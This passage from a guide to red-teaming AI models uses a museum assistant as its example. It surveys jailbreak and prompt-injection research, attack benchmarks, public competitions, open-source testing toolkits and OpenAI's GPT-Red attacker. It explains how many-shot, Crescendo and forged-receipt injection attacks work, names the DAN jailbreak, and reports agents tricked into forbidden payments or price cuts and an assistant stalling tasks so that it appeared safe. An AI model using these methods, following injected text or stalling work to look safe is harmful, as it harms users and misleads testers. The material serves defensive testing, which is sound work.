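Developers also train models to treat text differently according to its source, using an instruction hierarchy that ranks sources by authority. The provider's system rules usually come first, followed by the instructions of the developer who built the application, then the user's messages, and finally tool results and documents. If two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with more authority. The museum's assistant should answer in French if a visitor asks it to, because no higher instruction forbids it, but it should refuse if a visitor asks it to drop the museum's rules.

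*The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compares a language model to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges, so a stranger's code can reach private data. Operating systems solved this problem by giving programs different privileges, and the paper proposes teaching models to rank instructions in a similar way. It used three levels and trained GPT-3.5 on artificial examples of conflicting instructions. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the idea to five levels.

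The software that assembles the context labels each part with a role, and the model learns to give more weight to text with a higher role. It learns some of this by accident. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that the assistant nearly always obeys the system prompt in ordinary training conversations, which reinforces the same preference. If the software mislabels an email as a user message, a well-trained model becomes more likely to follow the instructions in it. Attackers can also put imitation labels in a document to make its text look more privileged.

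A team should test the role labels and the model separately. To test the labels, it records the assembled context and checks that every piece of text has the right role, which doesn't require running the model. To test the model, it gives it conflicting instructions from two levels at a time. With four levels, there are six pairs to test. The team should also include instructions that don't conflict, because a model that ignored every lower-ranked request would be useless.

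However many of these tests a model passes, its training has only made some answers less likely than others. Ordinary software can enforce a fixed rule. Suppose the museum's payment service refuses any refund to a card other than the one that paid. It compares the two card numbers and gives the same answer each time, whatever the model has read or requested. Testers repeat attacks on the model to estimate how often they succeed. To test the payment rule, they look for a case it doesn't cover, such as a booking paid for with a voucher, which the developers can then fix permanently.

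### Long inputs and gradual escalation in 2024

At the start of 2023, a typical context window, the most text a model can process at once, held about 4,000 tokens. By April 2024, some held a million. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) describes an attack that long windows made possible. The attacker fills the input with many invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, then adds the real question at the end. With a handful of exchanges, the model refused. As the researchers added more, up to 256, it became more likely to answer.

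The effect followed a power law, so each doubling of the number of examples lowered a measure of the model's resistance by the same proportion. Models improve at harmless tasks along a similar curve when the prompt contains more examples, so Anthropic thinks the attack exploits the same ability to learn from context. That may also explain why it often took fewer examples to break larger models. Training a model to refuse such inputs only raised the number of examples needed. Classifying and modifying inputs before they reached the model worked better, in one case cutting the attack success rate from 61% to 2%.

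*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), the peer-reviewed version of this work, reports success on the most widely used closed models of the time. In 2025 Hu and colleagues found many-shot jailbreaks that still worked on small open models, but there are few public results for the leading models of 2026. A team whose product accepts long documents should therefore do its own tests, measuring refusals at several input lengths.

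An attacker can also spread a request over a conversation. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) introduced Crescendo, an attack that starts with a harmless question and escalates by building on the model's own replies. The user may never state the harmful request, so a filter that checks each message has little to detect. The researchers ran the attack by hand, with at most four attempts per task, and succeeded on nearly every task they tried with ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama. In two cases, Gemini produced the forbidden text but an output filter blocked it.

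Testing defences only with single messages can miss weaknesses that appear over a conversation. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) describes defences that had cut the success rate of automated single-message attacks to nearly zero. People attacking over several messages broke them much more often, and the researchers published 537 of the successful conversations. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025), 54.2% of automated Crescendo attacks succeeded against a model with "circuit breakers", a defence that disrupts the model's internal activations when harmful content begins to form. This figure is uncertain because a model scored the attacks, and its scores didn't always match the researchers' judgements of what counted as success.

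### How newer models handle long conversations

Conley and Chang, at the technology company Cisco, tested 15 closed models in *Proprietary Problems* (2026). They gave each model 2,006 single prompts and made a total of 6,986 multi-turn attacks across all 15. The table shows attack success rates for three of the models.

| Model | Single prompts | Multi-turn attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
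| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |

Amazon's three Nova models, however, resisted multi-turn attacks better than single prompts, by 34.74 percentage points for Nova Lite. Turning on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast cut its multi-turn rate by 44.83 points. The multi-turn tests used different attacks from the single-prompt tests, so the number of turns may not explain the whole gap. Conley and Chang also tested the models without a product's filters. Cisco sells AI security tools.

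An earlier Cisco study of eight open-weight models found that multi-turn attacks succeeded at rates from 25.86% to 92.78%, two to ten times the single-turn rates, according to Computer Weekly's *Popular LLMs dangerously vulnerable to iterative attacks, says Cisco*.

Other studies find smaller or less consistent effects. In *Automating Deception* (2025), keeping the conversation history raised GPT-4o's average failure rate by 12.1 points but slightly lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's. *ADVERSA* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 in five conversations each. Four of the 15 conversations ended in a jailbreak, three of them in the first round, before any escalation. The sample is too small to rank the models, and Gemini faced fewer attacks than planned because the attacking model refused to write three of them.

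In *APort Vault*, Uchibeke (2026) replayed 4,371 attacks from a public contest in which people tried to make a simulated bank's assistant pay the wrong recipient. The 14 target models included Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. Each model received every attack twice, once as the attacker's last message alone and once as the full sequence of messages. Sending the full sequence made attacks based on forged receipts far more successful but did little for most other kinds. At one security level, the full sequences caused 113 forbidden transfers across the models, and 111 of these came from a single group of 103 forged-receipt attempts.

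In *MultiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a fixed set of 10,389 multi-turn attacks by repeatedly training models to write attacks and keeping those that worked. Its success rate on GPT-4.1-mini was up to 34.6 percentage points higher than the next best set's. However, the target models were all small or older, and a prewritten conversation can't adapt to the target's replies as Crescendo does.

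Putting all these rates in one ranking would be a mistake. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) does not compare published multi-turn rates because the studies differ in their harmful requests, turn limits, judges and stopping rules. *MT-JailBench* (2026) scored the same attack outputs with different judges and got substantially different success rates. A team should report the maximum number of turns, whether the attacker could see hidden signals from the target's safety system and whether each trial started from a clean state. It should also say whether success required one harmful reply or a completed harmful task.

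Long conversations are still a weakness in some recent models, but attack success rates now vary much more between models than they did in 2024, when success was nearly universal. A team can't infer its own model's multi-turn attack success rate from a single-prompt score.

### Scoring the attack and the user's task

When an assistant uses tools, a failure is usually an action that software can check for. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) has four simulated environments: an office workspace, a Slack team chat, a travel agency and a bank. Each environment has its own user tasks and attacker goals, and each pairing of a task with a goal is a test case. The workspace has 40 user tasks and 6 attacker goals, which makes 240 cases. The four environments together have 97 user tasks and 629 cases.

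In each case, the user asks for something ordinary, such as a summary of the day's appointments. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that the attacker's text sits in material the assistant will probably read while doing the task, such as the body of an email. When the assistant has finished, fixed functions check the environment to see whether, for instance, an email was sent or money was transferred. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as judge because a successful injection might also fool the judge.

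AgentDojo has three scores:

- *Benign utility* is the share of user tasks that the assistant completes when there is no attack.
- *Utility under attack* is the share of test cases in which it completes the user's task despite the attack, without harmful side effects.
- *Targeted attack success rate* is the share of test cases in which it achieves the attacker's goal.

Reports should name the benchmark version and its scoring rules. According to *SecOPD* (2026), AgentDojo 1.2.1 has 949 cases, 560 of them in the workspace suite. The paper measures utility under attack only by whether the assistant completes the user's task, so an assistant that also completes the attacker's task counts as a success for both the user and the attacker.

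InjecAgent combines 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions to make 1,054 cases. Each case begins after a tool has returned the malicious text, and tests what the assistant does next. A data-theft attack counts as successful only if the assistant obtains the data and sends it to the attacker. Zhan and colleagues found that attacks on GPT-4 with a standard agent prompt succeeded 24% of the time, and 47% when they added a fixed text to reinforce the attack. Without that text, the rate was 6.6% for a version of GPT-4 trained to use tools. These rates exclude invalid outputs, such as replies in the wrong format. InjecAgent does not score whether the assistant completed the user's request, although the researchers separately rated the relevance and clarity of its replies.

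If a test doesn't score whether the assistant completes the user's task, an assistant that does nothing looks perfectly safe. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 had an attack success rate of zero under its default prompt, but it often put off financial tasks whose details were incomplete. The researchers changed the prompt to tell the model it had enough information to act, which reduced the apparent safety that came from putting tasks off.

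Defences can have the same problem. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a filter called PIGuard reduced the success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attack on DeepSeek-v4-Pro from below 10% to zero. But it also cut the share of user tasks completed when no attack was present from 89.5% to 54.4%, which few owners would accept. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends reporting task performance and attack outcomes together, along with the software versions, the assistant's permissions and the exact boundary between trusted and untrusted parts.

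### What the public competitions found

Two large competitions on Gray Swan's platform in 2025 offered prizes for breaking assistants in simulated environments. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou and colleagues, 2025) reports on one held in March and April, which allowed both direct attacks in the chat and indirect ones in outside data. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later one, which allowed only indirect attacks.

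| | Zou and colleagues | Dziemian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Success rates | 5.7% direct, 27.1% indirect | 0.5% to 8.5%, depending on the model |

The success rates in the last row are not comparable. Zou and colleagues calculated theirs from user sessions. Dividing successes by attempts gives about 3.4% for their competition and 3.2% for the later one, but the two competitions used different models, tasks and rules.

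In the earlier competition, the success rates of direct and indirect attacks differed most for forbidden actions, where 36.8% of indirect attacks succeeded, compared with 4.2% of direct ones. For the museum, this suggests that a test of the refund tool should put more effort into emails than into chat messages. The researchers then replayed 4,700 selected attacks against 19 models, most of which broke nearly every policy tested within 10 to 100 attempts.

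Dziemian and colleagues usually also required the attack to stay hidden. In most scenarios, code checked whether the assistant had carried out the harmful action, and a judging model scored whether its final reply revealed the attack. If the attack stays hidden, a user who sees only the reply has no reason to suspect it. Testers should therefore compare the assistant's account of its actions with its tool logs.

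Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5%, and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Yet participants broke Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds. The attacks that broke it also worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, whereas attacks that broke weak models rarely worked on strong ones. Attacks that have broken a robust model are therefore especially useful in a test set.

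These rates don't predict how often attacks happen or succeed in ordinary use. Unlike most real attackers, participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound for attacks within a single turn. They did not test attackers who could respond to the assistant over several turns.

### Will better models solve the problem?

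Some newer models resist injections better. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 attacks from their competition, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. In the APort Vault tests, with no check on payments, only 140 of 76,842 runs (about 0.2%) sent money to a forbidden recipient. If resistance keeps improving, successful injections might become too rare to justify restricting what assistants can do.

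But greater capability alone doesn't seem to explain the improvement. In both competitions, a model's general ability was at most weakly linked to its resistance, and Dziemian and colleagues think the model family and its training matter more. Low attack success rates may also rise when attackers adapt. The attacks in APort Vault were replays, so their writers could not adjust them to each model. In *AutoDojo*, adaptive attacks on DeepSeek-v4-Pro succeeded 8.2% of the time, more often than the fixed attack did without a filter.

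Rare failures also become likely with enough attempts. If each email had an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who sent 200 would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

Some requests can't be handled safely just by reading the text more carefully. If a user asks an assistant to pay the bill in a file, the assistant has to take the account number from that file, and even an excellent model may be unable to tell from the file whether the number is genuine. In AutoDojo's banking tests on Gemini 2.5 Flash, attacks succeeded in 13.9% of cases when the user specified the task fully and 66.7% when the user left the action open.

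Limiting an assistant's permissions reduces the damage an injection can do. Debenedetti and colleagues had GPT-4o choose the tools it needed before it read any untrusted text, and made the rest unavailable. An assistant asked to summarise emails could then read them but not send any. This cut the attack success rate to 7.5%. The defence doesn't help when the user's task needs the same tools as the attack, as in 17% of their cases, or when the assistant can't plan its tools in advance. An injection might also remain in the context until a later task makes the tool it needs available.

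Developers can limit where data flows. For example, the museum could let its assistant send booking details only to the address on the booking. It could also have one model plan the work without seeing any emails, while isolated models read the emails and return only a date or a booking number. These designs still can't prevent an injection that only changes the returned value, such as text in a hotel listing that makes the model recommend that hotel.

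Uchibeke tested a limit enforced in software by running the same attacks with a check between the model and the payment tool. Forbidden transfers fell from 140 to zero in 69,297 runs, while 25,370 payments still went through. Uchibeke's company wrote the specification behind the check, and the test covered only payments in a simulated bank. A rule that compares each recipient with a list should block every recipient not on it, so the result mainly shows that the software worked and didn't stop permitted payments. A payment to an approved recipient passes the check even if nobody wanted it. In the museum's case, a refund may go to the right card without any member of staff having approved it, so the museum also needs the approval step.

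A team can test such a limit without first finding a successful injection. At one level of APort Vault, the assistant had no permission to pay anybody, but its instructions told it to call the payment tool anyway. The models made 9,385 transfer requests with the check in place, and the check denied all of them. The museum could run a similar test on its test copy by replacing the model with a short program that requests every refund the limit should block.

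## What a testing toolkit contains

A short program can test the museum's refund limit, but testing the whole assistant requires sending it hundreds of emails and questions, repeating each one several times, checking the answers and payment records, and keeping the evidence. Open-source toolkits automate much of this work. Four of the best known are garak, PyRIT, promptfoo and Inspect.

### One test, from connector to report

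A toolkit needs a connector to the target, a source of test cases, a runner that sends them and continues any conversation, and a judge that decides which results count as failures. If the target can take actions, the toolkit also needs a sandbox, which is an isolated environment with simulated tools and invented data. A log records enough detail to repeat the test, and a report summarises the results. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) also describes red-teaming as a system of components and surveys the software for building them.

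The four projects have their own names for the main parts, which correspond roughly as follows:

| Part | garak | PyRIT | promptfoo | Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connector | Generator | Target | Target | Model provider |
| Test cases | Probe | Dataset | Plugin | Dataset |
| Runner | Harness | Attack | Strategy | Solver |
| Judge | Detector | Scorer | Evaluation engine | Scorer |

To test whether an email can cause a refund that no member of staff approved, the museum would need two connections. One puts the hostile email in a test mailbox, and the other lets a simulated member of staff ask the assistant to deal with the morning's mail. PyRIT allows this, as Microsoft explains in its documentation, because the "target" of an indirect injection can be a storage account that a later target reads.

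The connector must also track sessions. If the application stores the conversation, every message of a multi-turn attack must go to the same session, or the attack becomes a series of unrelated messages. The next test needs a new session because the previous attack may otherwise influence its result. According to Promptfoo's *Release Notes*, its connector for web services gained built-in session support in January 2026.

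The simplest runner sends a prepared text and collects the answer. Many tests use a second model to write the attacks and a third to grade the answers, as the security company NVISO describes in *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming* (2026). The attacking model can also revise its text after each answer. In Promptfoo's *Architecture*, this loop continues until the grading model finds a failure or the attacker runs out of attempts. Such a run can show that an attack exists, but not how often it works, because the run stops at the first success.

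In the refund test, the assistant reads the email and may call the payment tool. That tool should connect to a dummy payment service, and any code the assistant runs should stay inside the sandbox. The UK AI Security Institute explains that Inspect runs outside the sandbox and sends commands into it when the model requests them. According to its *Sandboxing* guide, tool calls execute in the evaluation's main process, and only work such as running shell commands goes to the isolated environment. A refund tool that the museum's developers wrote as ordinary code would therefore run outside the sandbox and could reach the real payment service, unless they had replaced that service with a dummy.

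The sandbox should also enforce the network rules the team agreed at the start. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, runs its tests on a platform that won't start a task that requires internet access unless the run allows it.

Finally, the judge compares the dummy service's payments with the list of approvals. If it finds an unapproved refund, a developer should be able to trace the failure through the log, from the email and the assembled context to the tool request and the payment.

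### Four toolkits compared

NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* compares garak with nmap and Metasploit, programs that security testers use to scan networks and exploit known flaws. Version 0.18.0 has more than 190 probes, each of which tests for one kind of weakness and has its own recommended detectors. By default, garak runs every active probe and requests five answers to each prompt, so a score of 840/840 means 840 acceptable answers to 168 prompts. garak can also group its results by OWASP's list of risks and, according to NVIDIA's *CLI reference for garak*, calculate confidence intervals.

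NVIDIA's example shows why a raw score needs interpretation. On tests with encoded text, ChatGPT failed far more often than a small GPT-3 model, which was vulnerable to only two encodings. The small model may have been unable to read the other encodings.

PyRIT began as an internal tool for Microsoft's red team. Bullwinkel and colleagues credit it with moving their team from fully manual attacks to ones supported by automation. Version 1.2.1, described in Microsoft's *PyRIT*, combines a command-line scanner, a graphical interface for manual attacks, and a framework for writing new tests in Python. Its multi-turn attacks include Crescendo, and its "converters" change the form of a prompt, for instance by translating it or turning it into an image. Testers can combine these parts freely, which suits an experienced team but gives a beginner many decisions to make.

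promptfoo is meant for developers who want to test an application as they build it. They describe the application in a configuration file, and plugins write attacks to suit it. Strategies then determine how to deliver each attack, from a simple change of encoding to a conversation that adapts to the target's replies. Some plugins check access control. As Promptfoo's *How to red team LLM Agents* explains, they test whether somebody can trick an agent into reading records or using functions outside its intended scope. For the museum, that might mean a customer opening another customer's booking.

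Inspect is a general framework for evaluating models, and a red team can use it to build attacks. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* documentation, it comes with more than 200 ready-made evaluations, mostly of abilities such as coding and reasoning. It can run tool-using agents, including outside products such as Claude Code, over many turns, and can cap the messages, tokens, time and money a test uses. A team would have to write the museum's refund test itself, but could then review each action the assistant took.

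| | garak | PyRIT | promptfoo | Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Scanning for many known weaknesses | Building attacks, automated or by hand | Testing an application during development | Building evaluations, especially of agents |
| Conversations | Some adaptive probes | Built-in multi-turn attacks | Adaptive multi-turn strategies | Whatever the team's solver does |
| Agents | Agent probes | Mostly through the application's replies | Access-control tests | Runs agents with tools in a sandbox |
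| Judging | Detectors matched to each probe | Ready-made or custom scorers, often using a model | Detectors and a judging model | Text matching, a judging model or custom code |
| Maintainer | NVIDIA | Microsoft | OpenAI | UK AISI and the company Meridian Labs |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 | MIT | MIT | MIT |

Both licences let a team use and modify the code for free, but running the tests still costs money because an adaptive attack may call the target, the attacking model and the judge on every turn.

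### Who benefits from the comparisons

Published comparisons of these tools often come from organisations that stand to gain from the result. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026), a paper from Dreadnode, contrasts garak and PyRIT, which operators have to configure, with the company's own agent, which takes objectives in plain language and does the remaining work itself. An agent could well save setup time, but somebody still has to decide which harm to look for and check what the agent counted as a success.

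The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body with a less direct interest, tested PyRIT against a guide to red-teaming agents that it had written with OWASP AI Exchange. *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) rated the tool highly for automated conversations and record-keeping. Its main criticism was that PyRIT judged what an agent wrote and could not observe the agent's tool calls or internal state.

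The test predates PyRIT 1.0, which came out in July 2026, so some of its criticisms are out of date. One was that PyRIT had few ready-made connectors, but version 1.2.1 supports more than a dozen services and can operate a web application through a browser. The criticism about tool calls is more relevant, because a team can read the payment records but has to write its own connector and scorer to do so.

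The maintainers have commercial interests too. OpenAI (2026) announced in March that it was buying Promptfoo and would build the technology into Frontier, its platform for AI agents. In its *Red teaming* guide, OpenAI recommends promptfoo and offers business customers a managed service. Microsoft (2025) uses PyRIT in its own product, the AI Red Teaming Agent in Microsoft Foundry. These interests don't make the results wrong, and anyone can read the open-source code to see how it tests competitors' models.

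According to promptfoo's project description, evaluations run entirely on the user's machine, but according to its architecture guide, the program requests its red-teaming attacks from a cloud service. A team should therefore find out what information about its application leaves the organisation, and use invented data whatever the answer. OWASP's *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation* project has published criteria for assessing tools and vendors, which could help a buyer ask such questions.

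### Which stages the tools reach

| Stage | garak | PyRIT | promptfoo | Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's messages | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Documents and emails | Injection probes | Text placed where the target will read it | Context-poisoning tests | In an environment the team builds |
| Attention | No | No | No | Local models only, with extra software |
| Decoding | Repeated answers; settings where exposed | Settings where exposed | Settings where exposed | Settings where exposed, recorded in the log |
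| Output filter | If connected to the whole application | If connected to the whole application | If connected to the whole application | If the team includes it |
| Tool calls | Mostly through replies | Mostly through replies | Mostly through replies | Directly |

All four work mainly through inputs and outputs, so they cover the context best. They can also test decoding by repeating a request, but they can change the decoding settings only where the service allows it.

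Testers can't examine attention through an ordinary connector because it doesn't return the attention weights. Running an open model locally doesn't alone solve this. garak can load such a model, but its detectors still check the answers for failures.

White-box work needs the model's weights, hardware to run them on and a library that can read and change values inside the running model. Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute, partly supports this work because it can run local models through one such library, TransformerLens. The evaluator Apollo Research cited Inspect's interpretability tools as one reason for dropping its own framework after a three-month trial, according to the Institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, an announcement promoting Inspect.

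Hardware can be a serious obstacle. Recording attention takes far more memory than producing an answer, as Kawasaki and Lee's tests of detectors showed, and the institute's playbook has a separate part on using supercomputers to run the largest open models. Before changing any values inside the model, the team should check that the model gives the same answers inside the library as in normal use. Otherwise, the team may be explaining a failure that the library introduced.

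### Common faults

Public test cases become less informative over time. garak still includes DAN 11.0, a jailbreak prompt from the early days of ChatGPT, and any developer can download such prompts and train a model to refuse them. Passing these tests is then little evidence that the model will refuse attacks with new wording. Old cases are still useful for quickly checking that a known weakness hasn't come back, but the museum also needs attacks written for its own emails, refunds and bookings. Perez and colleagues found that generated attacks can lack variety too.

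Another common mistake is to connect the toolkit to the model and leave out the product around it. The museum's developers might give the tool their model provider's address and paste in the assistant's instructions. The tests would run without error, but they would bypass the search component, the output filter and the payment limit. To check the connection, a tester can send a harmless request containing an unusual word and look for that word in the application's logs. Promptfoo's *Getting started* guide notes that the scanner can attack any endpoint the tester's machine can reach, so the same check also helps confirm that the target is the test copy and not the live assistant.

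A broken connection can also look like a perfect defence. If the tool's password has expired, the application returns an error message, and a judge that checks only for harmful text finds none. Sending a few ordinary requests at the start and end of the run would reveal the problem.

Judges can make the opposite mistake and count a harmless reply as a successful attack. One of the Cloud Security Alliance's sample tests tells a model that it has been promoted to administrator, then uses a scorer that checks whether the model refuses. Suppose the museum's assistant replies to a similar message with "Certainly, I have approved the refund", but never calls the payment tool. Because the assistant didn't refuse, such a scorer could count the attack as successful although no money has moved. The scorer would also miss an attack in which the assistant issued the refund and then said it couldn't help.

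The alliance's sample test for memory poisoning has a related weakness. It tells the model about instructions it supposedly received earlier, but doesn't store anything in memory or open a new session. The alliance acknowledges that these tests simulate roles, permissions and memories. The results show how readily a model accepts a false claim, but not whether an attacker can change what the assistant remembers in a later session.

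If the failure is an action, the judge should read the records of that action. If it is a piece of text, the team usually needs a person or a model to judge it. The choice of model matters because a model that fails to detect an error while writing an answer may also miss it while grading. Some of Inspect's scorers use the model under test to grade its own answers unless the team chooses another.

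Even simple scoring code can be faulty. The UK AI Security Institute's *Changelog* for Inspect records that, until a fix in October 2026, two text-matching scorers gave full marks whenever the expected answer became empty after standard clean-up. A team can catch many such errors by testing the judge on a small set of answers whose correct scores the team already knows, including a blank reply, a clear refusal, confident nonsense and a real failure. garak has dummy targets for this purpose, including one that returns nothing and one that repeats the prompt. People still need to review a sample of real results, because a small judging error can distort a low success rate.

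Poor logs can make a sound result useless. If the museum records only that 3 of 50 attacks succeeded, nobody can tell a month later whether a different result comes from a repair, a new model version or a higher temperature. Inspect's logs include the model, its generation settings, and every input, output and score. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Log Files* guide, they also contain the identifiers that many providers assign to each request, so a team can ask the provider about a specific answer. If a reviewer corrects a score, the log keeps the original score and records the reviewer's name and reason. By default, Inspect stores the full exchange with the provider only for the first few calls and for errors, so a team that wants every exchange has to change this setting before testing starts.

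The toolkit's version belongs in the log as well. Inspect had eleven releases between 6 and 31 October 2026. One fixed a fault in which simultaneous requests to local models could all run with the first request's model and settings, so a comparison of two temperatures might have tested only one. Another changed the order in which some tests present text and images, and the developers warned that scores might shift. According to Rubinlake's *PyRIT*, version 1.0 of the tool changed the format of stored results, so teams have to convert older ones before the new version can use them.

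A team that wants to repeat an attack needs the exact messages, the starting state of the mailbox and memory, and the tool results the assistant received. Even then, random sampling may produce a different answer. Inspect's retry function resumes an interrupted run and reuses the finished cases rather than running them again. It also runs code specified in the log, so retrying a log from an untrusted source is unsafe.

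## Choosing between people, fixed test sets and automated attackers

The museum's toolkit can send attacks, repeat them and record the results, but it doesn't supply the attacks. They can come from people who try to break the assistant, from a fixed set written earlier, or from an automated attacker, which is a model that writes new attacks and revises them after seeing the assistant's replies.

| | People | Fixed test set | Automated attacker |
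|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | High for each round, in wages or prizes | Low once the set exists | Moderate with a ready-made tool, enormous for a specially trained model |
| Repeatability | Low, since another group will try other things | High, since every version gets the same inputs | Moderate, since the program can run again but will write different attacks |
| Variety | Wide in principle, though a few people often do most of the work | Only what the set contains | Many attacks, often variations on one idea |
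| Realism | High if the testers resemble the real users or attackers | Falls as attackers change their methods | Good for a persistent attacker, poor for an ordinary visitor |
| Going stale | Slow, since people adapt | Fast, once developers train on similar attacks | Slow if it adapts to the target |

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) shows how quickly a fixed set can become outdated. The company tests its models against two sets of known prompt injections. One targets connectors, which link a model to services such as email and calendars. The other has stronger attacks on web search and tool calls. The table gives the share of attacks each model resisted.

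| Model | Connectors | Search and tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 64.9% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.1% | 56.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 91.0% |

The connector set can no longer distinguish GPT-5.5 from GPT-5.6, so it is now useful mainly for checking that old weaknesses haven't come back.

The number of successful attacks is a poor measure of their variety. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that a larger set of successes may be one attack repeated many times, and that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. People also repeat themselves, as in the 2025 competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, where one contestant's template produced 63 nearly identical successes across 21 scenarios.

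### From prototype to daily use

People are most useful at the beginning, when nobody knows how the product will fail. A few of the museum's staff could spend an afternoon with the prototype and find problems in cases that no public test set covers, such as a refund for a school group that paid in two parts. Automating much at this point makes little sense because the assistant may work differently next week.

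Once the design settles, the developers can add each failure found so far to a fixed test set and run it after every change to the instructions, the model or the search component. If the score drops, they know roughly which change caused it. This would be much harder to tell if the attacks had changed as well.

Automated attackers are most useful shortly before release, when the team wants thousands of attempts on a nearly final product. People can then concentrate on the worst harms and on whatever the automated attacker handles badly. After release, automated attacks can continue in the background, as OpenAI plans for GPT-5.6, while human testers return when the product gains a new tool or a new group of users.

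### Training an attacker and its targets together

The museum would use a ready-made automated attacker, but OpenAI trained its own. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that specialises in finding prompt injections. OpenAI started from GPT-5.5 and trained it further, using about as much computing power as it used for the same stage of training its recent GPT-5 models. The researchers call this the largest documented safety training run.

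GPT-Red's threat model limits it to text that an outsider could plausibly control. It may change a single tool result or a few unprivileged files, such as a downloaded report, but not the file in which a user keeps standing instructions for an agent. It usually receives the user's latest message and the original text where its attack will go. It can also try a limited number of drafts on the target. After each one, it sometimes receives a record of everything the target did, often with the token probabilities. This is more than most real attackers get, since a stranger who emails the museum would see at most the assistant's reply.

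OpenAI adapted the training tasks from those it already used to teach its models ordinary work such as searching, handling email and writing code. For example, if the task is to summarise a mailbox, the training software chooses a model as the defender, marks the body of one email as the place for the attack, and gives GPT-Red a goal, such as making the defender send out simulated private data. GPT-Red tries drafts on the defender and submits a final version. The software inserts this version into the email and lets the defender continue from there.

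GPT-Red earns a reward if the defender follows the attack's instructions. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing the user's task, so it can't do well by refusing everything. Reinforcement learning then makes the rewarded behaviour more likely in each model, and the process, called self-play, repeats with a new task. As the defenders improve, old attacks stop earning rewards and GPT-Red has to find new ones.

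An attacker trained this way has a strong incentive to break the rules, for instance by editing parts of the conversation that no outsider could reach. Ordinary code and language models therefore check each attack, and invalid ones receive no reward. The rules may require an attack to match the format of a genuine tool result or stay below a set length.

GPT-Red also trained on some jailbreak tasks. In these, the checks also rejected attacks that already contained the forbidden material and only asked for something like a translation, as well as conversations that no real user would plausibly have. Checks like these can't remove every false success. One of OpenAI's test sets consists of short attacks by an earlier attacker that exploit ambiguous instructions or quirks in the scoring code, and their success may be weak evidence of how safe the model is.

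The researchers also had to keep the attacks varied. When they trained an attacker against a single defender, it often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training it against many defenders with different strengths encouraged attacks on each one's weaknesses. After an early run with nine defenders, attacks that had beaten one did not always work on the other eight.

### How GPT-Red compares with human testers

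OpenAI compared GPT-Red with people on scenarios from the 2025 competition, using its own copy of the test environment and GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios or their goals. According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and the human contestants in 13%.

Part of this gap comes from being able to test drafts on the target. An ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as the people when it wrote each attack without feedback, and much better when it could test and revise its drafts. GPT-Red, which had trained with this feedback, did best.

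The contestants could also watch the target's responses and try again, but they divided their time among 13 models, and GPT-5.1 joined only for the second of the two main rounds. They also usually had to hide the attack from the user, so a strict comparison would require GPT-Red to do the same. The result is good evidence that GPT-Red finds far more working attacks in a given set of scenarios than contestants did in 2025, but it doesn't show what the best contestants could do with the same feedback and unlimited time on one model.

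Wallace and colleagues warn against concluding that GPT-Red is better than people at everything. In the competition, the organisers had already chosen each scenario, where the attack would go and the harmful action. People may think of scenarios or whole classes of attack that GPT-Red would miss.

GPT-Red also worked outside the competition's scenarios. OpenAI's office has a vending machine run by an AI agent that sets prices and talks to customers through a messaging service. GPT-Red received a description of the system and practised on a simulation. It then got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents too, and cancel another customer's order. OpenAI reported the weaknesses to the machine's developer, Andon Labs.

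In another test, GPT-Red and an ordinary GPT-5.5 each attacked a coding agent in ten data-theft scenarios. GPT-5.5 kept up on the easier scenarios but stalled on the harder ones, where GPT-Red kept making progress. This suggests that a team with simple weaknesses left to fix may gain little from a specially trained attacker. The museum couldn't use GPT-Red because OpenAI keeps it internal to prevent its use against real products. Outsiders also can't rerun the company's tests with the same attacker for this reason.

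### How well GPT-5.6 resists

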